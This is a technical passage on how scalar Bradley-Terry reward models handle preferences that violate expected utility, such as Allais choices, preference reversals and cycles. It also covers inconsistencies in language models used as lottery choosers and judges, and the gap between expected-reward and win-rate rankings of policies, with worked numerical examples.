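Christina McGranaghan and colleagues proposed in 2024 using valuations to avoid this problem, and found no systematic violation of independence when they did so. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that noise can bias valuation tests too. They recommend checking whether the majority choice changes, since in the example its share stays above 50%. By this test, 41% of 143 earlier studies show the usual violation and 7% show the reverse. In the data of McGranaghan and colleagues, each pattern appears about 10% of the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid suggest that earlier researchers often chose lotteries likely to produce the effect.

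### Data that mix ratings with comparisons

Suppose raters prefer treatment plan p to plan q in a direct comparison but give q a higher rating when they rate each plan separately. What a developer should do depends on why this happens.

If the raters have cyclic preferences, their ratings and comparisons may all be accurate, and no scalar can fit both. Dropping the ratings would not help if the comparisons also included plans whose results are certain, because the same conflict would appear as a cycle in the comparisons. More labels would make the cycle clearer but would not remove it.

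If raters misstate their values because of the payment rule, the developer can change the rule or rely on the comparisons, which a scalar utility may still represent. This cause is unlikely when raters earn a flat fee, since their answers don't affect their pay.

If people judge plans differently when rating them than when comparing them, a separate scalar may fit each kind of label, but the two scalars would rank some plans differently. A model trained on both kinds would learn a compromise that depends on how many labels of each kind the dataset contains. The developer would have to decide which kind of judgement matters more, and collecting more of the same data would not settle that question.

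The experiments favour this explanation for selling prices, but it may not apply to ratings. Slovic and Lichtenstein found in 1968 that prices depended mainly on a gamble's payoffs, whereas ratings of its attractiveness, like choices, depended mainly on the chances of winning and losing. People's tendency to overprice long shots is therefore a poor basis for predicting how they will rate a risky plan from 1 to 7.

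If noise causes the reversals, one scalar may underlie both ratings and comparisons. The developer should then allow the two kinds of label to have different error rates, since treating them as equally reliable would give too much weight to the noisier kind. Repeated labels average out errors that are as likely to raise a rating as to lower it, but not lopsided errors, such as a tendency to rate hard-to-judge plans near the middle of the scale.

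A developer can test for these causes by asking the same raters to repeat some of their ratings and comparisons, and to compare each risky plan with one whose result is certain. If the answers change between repeats, noise is a likely cause. If the comparisons are stable and transitive but disagree with stable ratings, the raters are probably judging plans differently when they rate them than when they compare them. Only a cycle that persists across repeated comparisons would be good evidence that the raters' preferences have no scalar utility.

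## Fitting a scalar reward to comparisons of described gambles

Suppose each output describes a gamble, such as a treatment plan with its success rate, and the reward model reads the whole description before scoring it. A developer can ask three things of the score, each harder to achieve than the one before:

- Direction: in every pair, the preferred gamble has the higher score.
- Probability: the gap between two scores also gives the share of raters who prefer each gamble, through the Bradley-Terry formula.
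- Averaging: the score of a gamble also equals the probability-weighted average of the scores of its outcomes.

A score can match the direction of every preference between written descriptions exactly when the preferences form a weak order. Cycles break this condition, and so can an inability to compare options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person who must choose between options she cannot compare will look inconsistent, because she may pick at random and answer differently the next time. Suppose raters split evenly between two treatment plans for this reason. A Bradley-Terry model gives the two plans equal rewards, so it predicts that after a small improvement to one plan, most raters will choose that plan. If the split stays even, lack of preference is not transitive, and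 no scalar fits all the answers.

### Matching choice probabilities

The Bradley-Terry formula can be turned around to give

r(a) − r(b) = log[P(a ≻ b) / P(b ≻ a)].

The right-hand side is the log-odds of choosing a over b. Since r(a) − r(c) is the sum of r(a) − r(b) and r(b) − r(c), the log-odds of choosing a over c must equal the log-odds of a over b plus the log-odds of b over c. If 73% of raters prefer a to b and 73% prefer b to c, both log-odds are about 1, so the log-odds of a over c must be about 2, which means about 88% prefer a to c. Conversely, if log-odds add in this way for all outputs and no choice is unanimous, we can pick any output z and let r(a) be the log-odds of choosing a over z, and these rewards reproduce every probability.

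Preferences can be transitive and still fail this test. Consider three gambles, with invented shares of raters:

- A pays $100 with probability 0.3, otherwise nothing.
- B pays $32 with probability 0.9, otherwise nothing.
- C pays $30 with probability 0.9, otherwise nothing.

Suppose 55% of people choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 99% choose B over C, because B is plainly better than C. The majorities rank the gambles A, B, C. But the log-odds of A over B and of B over C add up to 4.8, so a Bradley-Terry model that matched both would predict that over 99% choose A over C, rather than 60%.

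No scalar reward can match all three shares, so the fitted rewards are a compromise. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives B a higher reward than A and predicts that only 39% of raters will choose A over B, although most raters prefer A. B's reward is high because raters choose it over C so often. Munos and colleagues cite an earlier example in which Elo ratings also fail to predict transitive preferences correctly.

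A more flexible noise model can fix this. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give each output a mean reward μ and a standard deviation, and average the Bradley-Terry probability over the resulting reward distributions. Means of about 9.1, 4.6 and 0 for A, B and C, with a standard deviation of 36 for A and almost zero for B and C, reproduce the three invented shares. The large standard deviation for A means that raters find it hard to compare with the other two.

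This spread does not measure the risk in the gamble, because raters may agree closely about a very risky plan and disagree about a safe one. Sun and colleagues designed their measure to detect inconsistent labels and unfamiliar inputs. The extra parameter also does not help with cycles, because the averaged probability exceeds 50% exactly when the first output has the higher mean. The majority choice therefore still follows a single number per output.

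### Fitting the Allais choices

A reward model that scores whole descriptions can represent preferences that violate independence. In Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais choices, 80% of respondents chose $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, but 65% chose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. A Bradley-Terry model matches both shares if it scores the certain $3,000 1.39 points above the 80% chance of $4,000, and the 20% chance of $4,000 0.62 points above the 25% chance of $3,000. No gamble appears in both choices, so the model can fit both gaps at once.

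The two choices do conflict if a gamble's score must be the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' rewards. Set the reward for winning nothing to zero. The score gap in the first choice is r($3,000) − 0.8r($4,000). The gap in the second is 0.25r($3,000) − 0.2r($4,000), which is a quarter as large and has the same sign. An averaging model that predicts that 80% will choose the certain $3,000 must also predict that 59% will choose the 25% chance of $3,000, but only 35% did. If both choices supply equally many labels, the best-fitting averaging model predicts 75% for the certain $3,000 and 57% for the 25% chance.

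A gamble's reward can equal the average of its outcomes' rewards only if the raters' preferences satisfy independence, but independence is not enough if the rewards must also match choice probabilities. Suppose raters rank gambles by average payoff, which satisfies independence, but the log-odds of their choices equal the difference in the logarithms of the average payoffs. The reward that matches these choices is the logarithm of a gamble's average payoff, which is generally not the average of the logarithms of its possible payoffs.

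Benavoli and colleagues recommend learning a utility for whole options. They encode each option as one list of numbers that includes its outcome in each state of the world, and do not require the utility to split into probabilities and outcome utilities. If the person's choices have that structure, the learned utility can still be written that way.

A reward model that reads text can also treat different probabilities as the same. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) shows that the Allais choices can be consistent with expected utility when the language describing the gambles has only finitely many levels of likelihood, each covering a range of probabilities. For example, if 10% and 11% fall in the same level, a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million seem equally likely, so the larger prize is more attractive.

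Because of this flexibility, a model that scores whole descriptions has to learn from examples how the score changes with the probabilities, and it may incorrectly score a gamble unlike those in its training data. An averaging model, by contrast, can score any gamble between $3,000 and $4,000 once it has learned the rewards for those two amounts.

### Why the model cannot reproduce a reversal

A reward model can also score descriptions of sure sums, so a gamble's certainty equivalent under the model is the sure sum with the same score. The scores form a weak order, so the earlier proof applies if larger sure sums score higher and every gamble has such a sum. The model's certainty equivalents then always rank gambles in the same order as its choices, whatever comparisons it was trained on and whether or not it scores gambles by averaging over their outcomes.

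The people in Fishburn's example chose p over q but valued p at $25 and q at $27. A reward model trained only on that choice will give p the higher reward, while one trained only on comparisons of each gamble with various sure sums will give q the higher reward and wrongly predict that these people choose q.

Adding Bradley-Terry noise does not remove this constraint. In the model, a gamble's certainty equivalent is the sum of money that raters would choose over the gamble half the time, so the gamble that most raters choose should also have the higher median valuation. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* rejects noise models with this property because its participants' choices and sure-money valuations favoured different lotteries.

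A reward model could get around the argument because it scores an output given a prompt, and "Which gamble would you rather have?" and "What is the least you would sell this gamble for?" are different prompts. The model could learn to score p above q as an answer to the first, and to score "$25" highest for p and "$27" highest for q as answers to the second. It would then reproduce both sets of human responses, but its scores for one question would be unrelated to its scores for the other. A developer who wanted the model to choose among p, q and a sure $26 would still have to decide which question's scores to use.

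### Fitting a cycle

We can use the lotteries p, q and s from the worked example of SSB utility to see what happens when a reward model is trained on a preference cycle. Lottery p is an 80% chance of $30, q is a 35% chance of $100, and s is $20.50 for certain. The SSB scores were φ(p, q) = 0.76, φ(q, s) = 0.42 and φ(s, p) = 0.35, so p is preferred to q, q to s, and s to p.

SSB theory doesn't specify how often people choose each option, so the following original calculation assumes that they choose with probability σ(φ). Under this assumption, 68% choose p over q, 60% choose q over s, and 59% choose s over p. The log-odds around this cycle add up to 1.53, but in any Bradley-Terry model they must add up to zero.

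With unlimited data and equal numbers of the three comparisons, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.13 for p, −0.02 for s and −0.10 for q. The table compares this fit with two that use only some of the comparisons.

| Choice | Raters | Equal numbers of all three | Only comparisons with s | Only p against q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p over q | 68% | 56% | 32% | 68% |
| q over s | 60% | 48% | 60% | no prediction |
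| s over p | 59% | 46% | 59% | no prediction |

The scalar fitted to all three comparisons predicts only one majority correctly, although a scalar that ranked p first, q second and s third would predict two. The fit understates every majority by 12 percentage points. In log-odds, training subtracts roughly a third of the excess 1.53 from each comparison, and only the preference for p over q is strong enough to stay positive.

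If a prediction counts as correct when the rater chose the gamble with the higher reward, this model gets 49.8% of individual labels right, slightly worse than a coin toss. The p, q, s ranking would get 57% right, and a model free to predict each pair separately would get 62%. Training minimises the average of −log σ rather than the number of wrong predictions. The model's average loss is better than a coin toss's, but the improvement is only about a tenth of what the true choice probabilities would give.

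More decisive raters would not help. If every rater chose p over q, q over s and s over p every time, each gamble would win one of its two comparisons. The best fit would then give all three the same reward, so the model would predict an even split on every comparison even though the raters were unanimous.

The exact percentages depend on the assumption about σ(φ), because doubling φ makes choices more decisive while representing the same preferences. The fitted ranking is still p, s, q after doubling.

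### The choice of comparisons

The last two columns of the table rank p and q in opposite orders. If raters only compare each gamble with the sure sum s, the fit puts q 0.42 above s and s 0.35 above p, which places q 0.76 above p (the figures don't add exactly because of rounding). If they only compare p with q directly, the fit puts p 0.76 above q. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and each model fits its own data perfectly. The two gaps are almost equal by coincidence, but any cycle of this kind would make the two fits rank p and q in opposite orders.

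Munos and colleagues prove a general result that explains how the mix of comparisons affects the fit. Suppose the two outputs in each comparison come independently from a distribution π. Write P(y ≻ π) for the probability that a rater prefers y to a random draw from π. With unlimited data and a reward that can take any value for each output, the best Bradley-Terry model satisfies

P(y ≻ π) = P_BT(y ≻ π)

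for every output y that π can produce, where P_BT is the model's prediction.

The proof takes the derivative of the expected log-likelihood with respect to r(y). The derivative equals π(y) times the difference between y's average win rate in the data and in the model, so raising r(y) improves the fit whenever the model's rate is too low. At the best fit the difference must be zero, so the model matches each output's average win rate, but it can still get individual comparisons wrong. For p in the equal-sampling fit, the average win rate is 53% in both the data and the model, counting a comparison of p with itself as 50%.

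The second result follows from this. If no Bradley-Terry model captures the preferences perfectly, changing π while keeping the same set of possible outputs can change the fitted reward gaps. In the proof, one opponent whose result against y the old model predicts wrongly becomes more common. This changes y's true average result and the old model's prediction of it by different amounts, so the old rewards no longer satisfy the condition.

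In the worked example, if p and q are equally common, the fitted model ranks q above p when s makes up more than about 49% of the outputs, and p above q when s makes up less. A developer could reverse the ranking unintentionally, for example by adding comparisons with sure outcomes to measure how raters value risk.

Repeatedly collecting data from the current policy could cause the reward to cycle. When almost all outputs are p, nearly every informative comparison involves p, and s gets the highest reward because it is the only option that beats p. Training then moves the policy towards s. Once s is common, q gets the highest reward, and once q is common, p does. A strong penalty for moving away from the reference policy would slow or stop this process, but more labels would not.

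The fit can depend on how often each pair is sampled even when the preferences contain no cycles. In the example with A, B and C, the model ranks B above A only because raters often compare B with C. Without C, the model would rank A above B, as the majority does.

### Learning rewards for outcomes

Some developers want to value actions whose outcomes they can simulate, so they need to average the reward over those outcomes. Tung and colleagues simulated a robot moving among pedestrians and tested what happens when the learner assumes expected utility but the user's preferences do not follow it.

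The comparisons came from three kinds of simulated user. One ranked actions by expected utility, and the other two followed cumulative prospect theory with moderate or strong distortions. All users had the same underlying reward, a weighted sum of five features such as progress and number of collisions. Two learners used the Bradley-Terry loss to fit these comparisons. One assumed expected utility and fitted only the weights, while the other fitted the weights and the parameters of prospect theory together.

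The measure was action regret, the value lost when the learner picks a different action from the one the user's true model would pick. When the user followed expected utility, the simpler expected-utility learner had the lowest regret. When the user followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily with more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher.

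The likely reason is that the simpler learner can represent attitudes to risk only as attitudes to outcomes. Under the strong set of parameters, a user gives a 2% chance of the worst outcome a weight of about 14%. If a collision were the only outcome that mattered, an expected-utility learner that saw only such small risks would estimate collisions to be seven times as bad as the user thinks. It would then apply the same penalty to actions with a 50% chance of collision, which the user weights at only 43%, and overstate the user's aversion to those actions about eightfold.

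The experiment gives only limited support for using prospect theory with real people. All the users were simulated, and those on whom the prospect-theory learner did better followed the same formula that it assumed. Tung and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave tests with people for later work. Cumulative prospect theory also gives each action a single value, so neither learner could represent a user with cyclic preferences.

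The regret measure defines success by the user's distorted weights, but someone who overweights rare collisions might, on reflection, consider this a mistake. Unlike the simpler learner, a learner that estimated the reward weights separately from the distortions would let the developer decide whether to keep the distortions.

Assuming expected utility can cause trouble even when it is correct. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, study models in which the chance of choosing one lottery over another depends on the gap in expected utility, as in Bradley-Terry. They show that under two standard families of utility function, a more risk-averse person will sometimes choose the riskier lottery more often than a less risk-averse person. (This kind of reversal is a difference between two people and does not involve prices.)

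In their example, Anne's utility is proportional to x^0.2 and Bob's to x^0.7, so Anne is more risk-averse. Both choose with normally distributed noise, and Anne's noise is smaller. When offered either $8 for certain or an even chance of $4 or $12, Anne takes the sure amount 60% of the time and Bob 57%. If every amount is tripled, Anne takes the sure amount 62% of the time and Bob 65%. Tripling the amounts multiplies the utility gap between the two options by 3^0.2, or about 1.25, for Anne and by 3^0.7, or about 2.16, for Bob. Because the noise stays the same, Bob chooses his preferred option, the sure amount, much more consistently, and now takes it more often than Anne does.

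Sung and Wincelberg prove that for these utility functions, the problem remains whatever noise distribution is chosen for each person. Letting the noise vary smoothly from pair to pair doesn't help either. They recommend other families of utility function that avoid the problem, such as certain mixtures of the standard ones.

A network that scores whole descriptions does not assume such a formula, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But it does apply when a developer fits one of these formulas to each rater's comparisons and then averages over outcomes. The developer could then wrongly predict, from comparisons with small stakes, which raters would be most cautious when the stakes are large.

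### Language models choosing between lotteries

Language models increasingly act as raters, so their preferences also matter for reward modelling. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between the two outcomes in pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They modelled each outcome's utility as a normal distribution, which allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. The fit was better for larger language models. For the largest, the probability of a preference cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1%.

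For lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, *Utility Engineering* compared the utility inferred from a model's choices with the probability-weighted average utility of the outcomes. The mean difference between the two was smaller in more capable models. The same trend held when the model had to work out the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average over the individual candidates.

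These results are good evidence that one number per outcome describes many of the models' choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) later supported this part of the claim. It fitted utilities for seven newer models in four domains, and the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fit, with a minimum of 88.9%. However, its title refers to a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

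The test provides less evidence about preference reversals. A reversal requires a cycle among two gambles and a sure sum of similar value. In the worked SSB example, the cycle appears only when q's chance of winning falls within a narrow range. Sets of three drawn from 500 varied outcomes will rarely include such a close comparison, so a model could have cyclic preferences of this kind and still show almost no cycles in the test.

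A falling average error is also a weak test of independence, because a model could have small errors on most lotteries and still make the Allais choices. The error depends partly on the utility scale, which Mazeika and colleagues infer from how consistently a model chooses. A model could therefore satisfy independence perfectly and still have an error because its choice noise does not match its attitude to risk. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests the axioms of expected utility separately, which is more informative.

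*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) conflicts with the claim that larger models behave more like ideal expected-utility maximisers. It put 16 questions from the psychology literature to models 100 times each, and reports that larger models become more human-like in preference tasks, including those where people depart from expected utility. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) found that ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 generally satisfied transitivity, with violations only in versions trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

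A model's choices can also depend on the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option appears indifferent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models were coherent about the economic content of options but often gave identical portfolios different weights when the labels or positions changed.

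The same work notes that when a model must answer with a single token, its choice rule is exactly the logit model that economists use for random utility. A scalar reward may still fail to represent the model's preferences, because Bradley-Terry requires each gamble to keep the same score in every pair. The model computes the scores for the answers "A" and "B" from a prompt that contains both gambles, so a gamble's score can change with the alternative.

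For many gambles, current models stay close to average payoff. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models gambled instead of taking a sure option:

| Model | Gamble has higher average | Gamble has lower average | Averages equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |

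Average payoff is a scalar, so a model that always chose the option with the higher average would never show a reversal. When the averages are equal, the choice depends on other factors. GPT-5-nano took 14% of such gambles in one condition of the same study and 44% in another. Reversal experiments usually need gambles of similar value, where these models' choices are least predictable.

### Do language models reverse their preferences?

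*llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a preregistered experiment posted on LessWrong, reports that language models show the human pattern of choosing the safer gamble but pricing the riskier one higher. Position bias and missing data are unlikely explanations because the experiment balanced the order of the gambles, there were no full refusals, and the software failed to read only nine answers.

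One suggestion in the post is that asking for a choice may draw attention to the probability of winning, while asking for a selling price may draw attention to the prize. This is close to the leading explanation for people's behavior. Response length is a possible confound, since models wrote about ten times as many visible tokens at the highest reasoning settings as at the lowest (452 against 47). But length cannot explain everything, according to the post, because Google's Gemini wrote no more at its highest setting than at its lowest.

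Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) also compared prices with choices in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, but did not count reversals. They asked Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, about gambles that pay $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. In one procedure they asked the model for a certainty equivalent for each gamble. In the other it made 3,000 choices, each between the gamble it had just chosen and a new one. Gambles it preferred lasted more rounds, which gave a map of its preferences.

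The two maps clearly differed, and the one from choices showed much finer gradations. Some of the difference may come from coarse prices, as when a model gives many gambles the same round number. The choice procedure also uses a Bradley-Terry acceptance rule, which assumes that every gamble has a single value. If the model's preferences were cyclic, the procedure would still produce a map, but it could not be read as a ranking.

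Prices from language models can be wrong for simpler reasons. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) found that GPT-4o often misread the size of certainty equivalents for gambles that lose money on average, so an apparent preference reversal on such a gamble may reflect a mistake about negative numbers. Asking the model to choose between each gamble and a series of sure sums, as Loomes and Pogrebna did with people, would avoid stated prices.

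### AI judges that rate and compare

Developers also use language models to judge ordinary answers, either by rating each answer or by comparing two. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the two methods disagree. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and ratings from 1 to 5, the methods conflicted in 23.3% of pairs. These answers do not describe gambles, but a conflict has the same form as a preference reversal if the judge rates one answer higher but prefers the other when comparing them.

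Wang and colleagues also count a pair as a conflict if the ratings are equal but the judge picks a winner, or if the ratings differ but the comparison is a tie. When ratings are spread evenly over five levels, a fifth of randomly drawn pairs will have equal ratings. A judge with a perfectly consistent underlying scale could therefore show a conflict rate of up to 20% from rounding alone. Wang and colleagues balanced their data across rating levels, so rounding could account for much of the 23.3%.

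The results of their own remedy also support this. They asked for ratings on a finer scale, averaged the possible ratings weighted by the judge's probability for each, and combined the judge's probabilities from both orders of each pair. The conflict rate fell to 14.9%. The share of small groups of answers with intransitive comparisons fell from 15.2% to 4.4%, and most of the original violations had involved ties. The remaining conflicts may still include ties, so 14.9% is an upper limit on true reversals in these data.

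Other judges use even less of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that preferred answers often scored above 8 out of 10, while two judges gave rejected answers an average score between 7 and 8. Ties were frequent, and small random changes in a rating could easily change the order of two answers.

Comparisons have the opposite weakness, because the judge must pick a winner even when the answers are about equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the mean gap between the ratings of the two answers was 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither gap was significant overall. Both judges still picked winners when comparing the answers, but where the ratings were nearly equal, they often changed their verdict when asked again.

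Near-ties of this sort make up much of the measured inconsistency, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that they are often the comparisons that matter least for recovering a ranking. A judge that wavers between two nearly equal answers is a minor problem for a scalar reward model, because a small reward gap describes that behaviour well. A judge that consistently prefers one answer but consistently rates the other higher is a more serious problem, and an overall conflict rate does not distinguish between these two cases.

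## Expected reward against win rate for policies that randomise

Raters compare individual answers, but a developer often has to choose between policies, each of which is a probability distribution over answers. The standard training objective ranks policies by expected reward, while evaluations often rank them by win rate, the probability that a rater prefers an answer drawn from one policy to an answer drawn independently from the other.

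Expected reward and win rate can rank policies differently even when the reward model is perfect. Suppose there is only one prompt, and raters prefer output x to output y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)) for every pair. The Bradley-Terry model is then exactly right, and one number per output predicts every comparison between outputs, but it is still unclear how to rank policies.

### Win rate as an SSB utility

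Take the win rate of policy π against policy π′ and subtract one half:

φ(π, π′) = Σₓ Σᵧ π(x)π′(y)[σ(r(x) − r(y)) − ½].

The win rate of π minus one half is positive exactly when π wins more than half the time. Swapping the two policies changes only its sign, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), and it is linear in each policy. It is therefore a skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, with single outputs taking the place of the sums of money in Fishburn's gambles.

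Expected reward also has a pair function, r(x) − r(y). An SSB function is unique up to a positive factor, so expected reward and win rate rank all policies alike only if σ(r(x) − r(y)) − ½ is the same multiple of r(x) − r(y) for every pair of outputs. The multiple changes with the reward gap because σ is not linear. A gap of 1 puts the win rate 23 percentage points above one half, and a gap of 2 puts it only 38 points above. So if three outputs have different rewards, the two rules rank some pair of policies differently.

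Expected reward and win rate disagree only slightly when all the rewards are close together, because σ(z) is almost exactly ½ + z/4 near zero. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) shows that the part of the win rate that is not a difference between two scores shrinks with the cube of the reward gaps, while the win rate's distance from one half shrinks only in proportion to them. For a gap of 0.5, the linear approximation gives 62.5% and the true win rate is 62.2%. For a gap of 5, the approximation gives an impossible 175% and the true win rate is 99.3%. Expected reward is therefore a poor substitute for win rate when some outputs nearly always beat others.

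### When the two rules choose different policies

Munos and colleagues give an example with three outputs, whose rewards are 0, log 9 (about 2.20) and log 2 (about 0.69). The developer has to choose between two policies:

- The mixture writes the first output with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3.
- The other policy always writes the third output.

The mixture has the higher expected reward, 0.732 against 0.693. But the third output beats the first in 2/3 of comparisons and the second in 2/11, so its win rate against the mixture is

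2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 50/99, or about 50.5%.

Expected reward gives more weight to the second output's large lead than win rate does. The second output's reward is 1.50 above the third's, and the third's is 0.69 above the first's. Weighted by 1/3 and 2/3, these leads come to 0.50 for the mixture and 0.46 against it, so the mixture has a higher expected reward than the third output. The second output's win rate against the third is 32 points above 50%, and the third's win rate against the first is 17 points above 50%. With the same weights, these leads come to 10.6 points for the mixture and 11.1 against it, so the third output beats the mixture more often than it loses.

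A developer would need about 38,000 comparisons to tell a win rate of 50.5% from a tie with 95% confidence. Expected reward and win rate can disagree by much more, though. In the earlier example of summaries, one policy was always decent and the other was brilliant three times in ten and otherwise useless. If the rewards are 2 for decent, 10 for brilliant and 0 for useless, the erratic policy has the higher expected reward, 3 against 2, but the steady policy wins 62% of comparisons.

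In both examples, a policy that always wrote the highest-reward output would be best by either rule. Replacing any output with a higher-reward one raises both expected reward and the win rate against every opponent, because σ is increasing. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove a version of this for a family of objectives. The two rules can therefore pick different policies only if something rules out always writing the highest-reward output. Munos and colleagues allow only policies that write the first output exactly twice as often as the second.

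Real developers also face restrictions. For example, someone choosing between two finished models can't pick a third that always writes the best answer. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy is a softer restriction with a similar effect. When the objective is expected reward, the optimal policy under this penalty weights each output's reference probability by e^(r/τ). When the objective is the win rate against a fixed opponent, the output's win rate against that opponent, which can't exceed 1, replaces r.

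Suppose the opponent always writes an output with reward 0, and the policy can write outputs with rewards 5 and 10. With τ = 1, the expected-reward objective multiplies the odds of the better output over the other by 148. Against this opponent, the two outputs win 99.3% and 99.995% of the time, so the win-rate objective multiplies the odds by only 1.007, or 1.03 if the penalty is four times weaker. Moving from a very good output to an excellent one barely raises the win rate unless the opponent also improves.

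How much this matters in practice is less clear. Zhang and Ranganath trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, on two datasets of comparisons, using objectives based on win rate, expected reward and the logarithm of the preference probability. They then measured each trained model's win rate against the original. No objective was consistently best. With the same kind of learned reward model, the expected-reward objective led to a higher win rate than the win-rate objective in six of eight settings. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the win-rate objective can only range from 0 to 1, which makes the same penalty relatively stronger. How low the training loss fell predicted the final win rate better than the choice of objective did, so difficulties in optimisation probably hid much of the difference between the objectives.

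### Cycles among policies

Comparing policies by win rate can produce a cycle, but comparing them by expected reward can't, because each policy gets a single number. Munos and colleagues use three policies, each of which draws one of three numbers with equal probability, and the larger number always wins. Each policy beats the next in 5 of 9 cases, and the third beats the first equally often, as with non-transitive dice. The table shows an original calculation that treats the same numbers as rewards and applies the Bradley-Terry formula.

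| Policy | Rewards, equally likely | Expected reward | Next policy in the cycle | Win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | π₂ | 50.3% |
| π₂ | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | π₃ | 53.0% |
| π₃ | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | π₁ | 53.0% |

The raters' preferences between single outputs are transitive, and a scalar reward predicts all of them. The cycle comes entirely from averaging win probabilities over random draws.

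This cycle also depends on how consistently raters choose. Halving every reward makes raters less consistent but leaves the order of the outputs unchanged. The three expected rewards are still equal, but π₂ now beats π₁ 50.9% of the time, and the cycle disappears.

Other cycles remain, however. Whenever four outputs have four different rewards, some policies over them form a cycle. To see this, call the outputs a, b, c and d, from best to worst. If win rates ranked policies in a weak order, φ would have the weighted-utility form, and this equation would hold:

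φ(a, c)φ(b, d) = φ(a, d)φ(b, c) + φ(a, b)φ(c, d).

Under Bradley-Terry, an algebraic identity due to Issai Schur shows that the right side of the equation exceeds the left by 16 times the product of the six pair scores. All six are positive, so the equation fails, and no scalar utility over policies can match the win rates. Schur's identity also implies that no policy ties with every other policy. By Nakamura's result on cycles, there are then three policies such that the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. If the rewards are close together, the margins in such a cycle are tiny.

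With only three outputs, a weighted utility can always match the win rates. In the first example from Munos and colleagues, one number per policy can therefore rank every policy by win rate, but that number cannot be an expected reward.

The two sides of the equation are also the two sides of Fishburn's condition for a preference reversal, with outputs in place of sums of money. Here the inequality points the other way, so win rates produce the opposite of the usual human pattern. An invented example has two policies and one fixed output:

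- p writes an output with reward 6 half the time and one with reward 0 otherwise.
- q writes an output with reward 9 four times in ten and one with reward 0 otherwise.
- s always writes an output with reward 2.

The counterpart of a certainty equivalent is the reward of a single output that ties with the policy. This reward is 3 for p and about 1.6 for q, yet q beats p in 54% of direct comparisons. The preferences also form a cycle with the output s, since p beats s 55% of the time and s beats q 53% of the time.

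A developer who tests models against a fixed baseline could favour a model that loses to another in a direct comparison. With s as the baseline, p scores 55% and q scores 47%, so p looks better, even though q beats p directly.

### Which rule measures a preference between policies

Zhang and Ranganath argue from two requirements that a form of win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data. The evaluation of one output against another must be an increasing function h of the probability that raters prefer the first. The evaluation of a policy that mixes two others must be the weighted average of their evaluations, and the same must hold for mixtures of opponents and of prompts. Only the average of h(P) satisfies both requirements, where P is the preference probability for each pair of sampled outputs.

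This doesn't settle the dispute, because h can be any increasing function and the comparisons don't determine which one is right. The result is the win rate if h leaves the probability unchanged, and the difference in expected reward if h converts the probability to log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91% under log-odds, but less than a fortieth as much under win rate.

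The second requirement is also a strong assumption. Zhang and Ranganath defend it by arguing that an evaluation should weight each output by how often the model writes it. But a person can accept those frequencies and still care about something that averaging leaves out, such as whether the answers vary. Allais made the same objection to averaging over the outcomes of a gamble.

The main objection to win rate is that it hardly depends on how bad a rare bad output is. Suppose one policy always writes an output with reward 0. Another writes one with reward 1 nine times in ten and a harmful one otherwise. If the harmful output has a reward of −5, the second policy wins 65.9% of comparisons. If its reward is −50, the second policy still wins 65.8%. The win rate barely changes because an output can do no worse than lose a comparison, and the harmful output was already almost certain to lose at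 −5. The second policy's expected reward, however, falls from 0.4 to −4.1, which ranks it below the first policy instead of above it.

Expected reward also has a problem, because it depends on the sizes of reward gaps and no rater said that the harmful output was ten times as bad. The size of a gap comes from how often raters agree and an assumption about their noise. Suppose raters prefer output a to output z 90% of the time and output b to z 99% of the time. One policy always writes a, and another writes b or z with equal probability. The table sets z's reward to 0 and compares the Bradley-Terry model with one that assumes normally distributed noise.

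| Noise model | Reward of a | Reward of b | Expected reward, always a | Expected reward, b or z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 2.20 | 4.60 | 2.20 | 2.30 |
| Normal | 1.28 | 2.33 | 1.28 | 1.16 |

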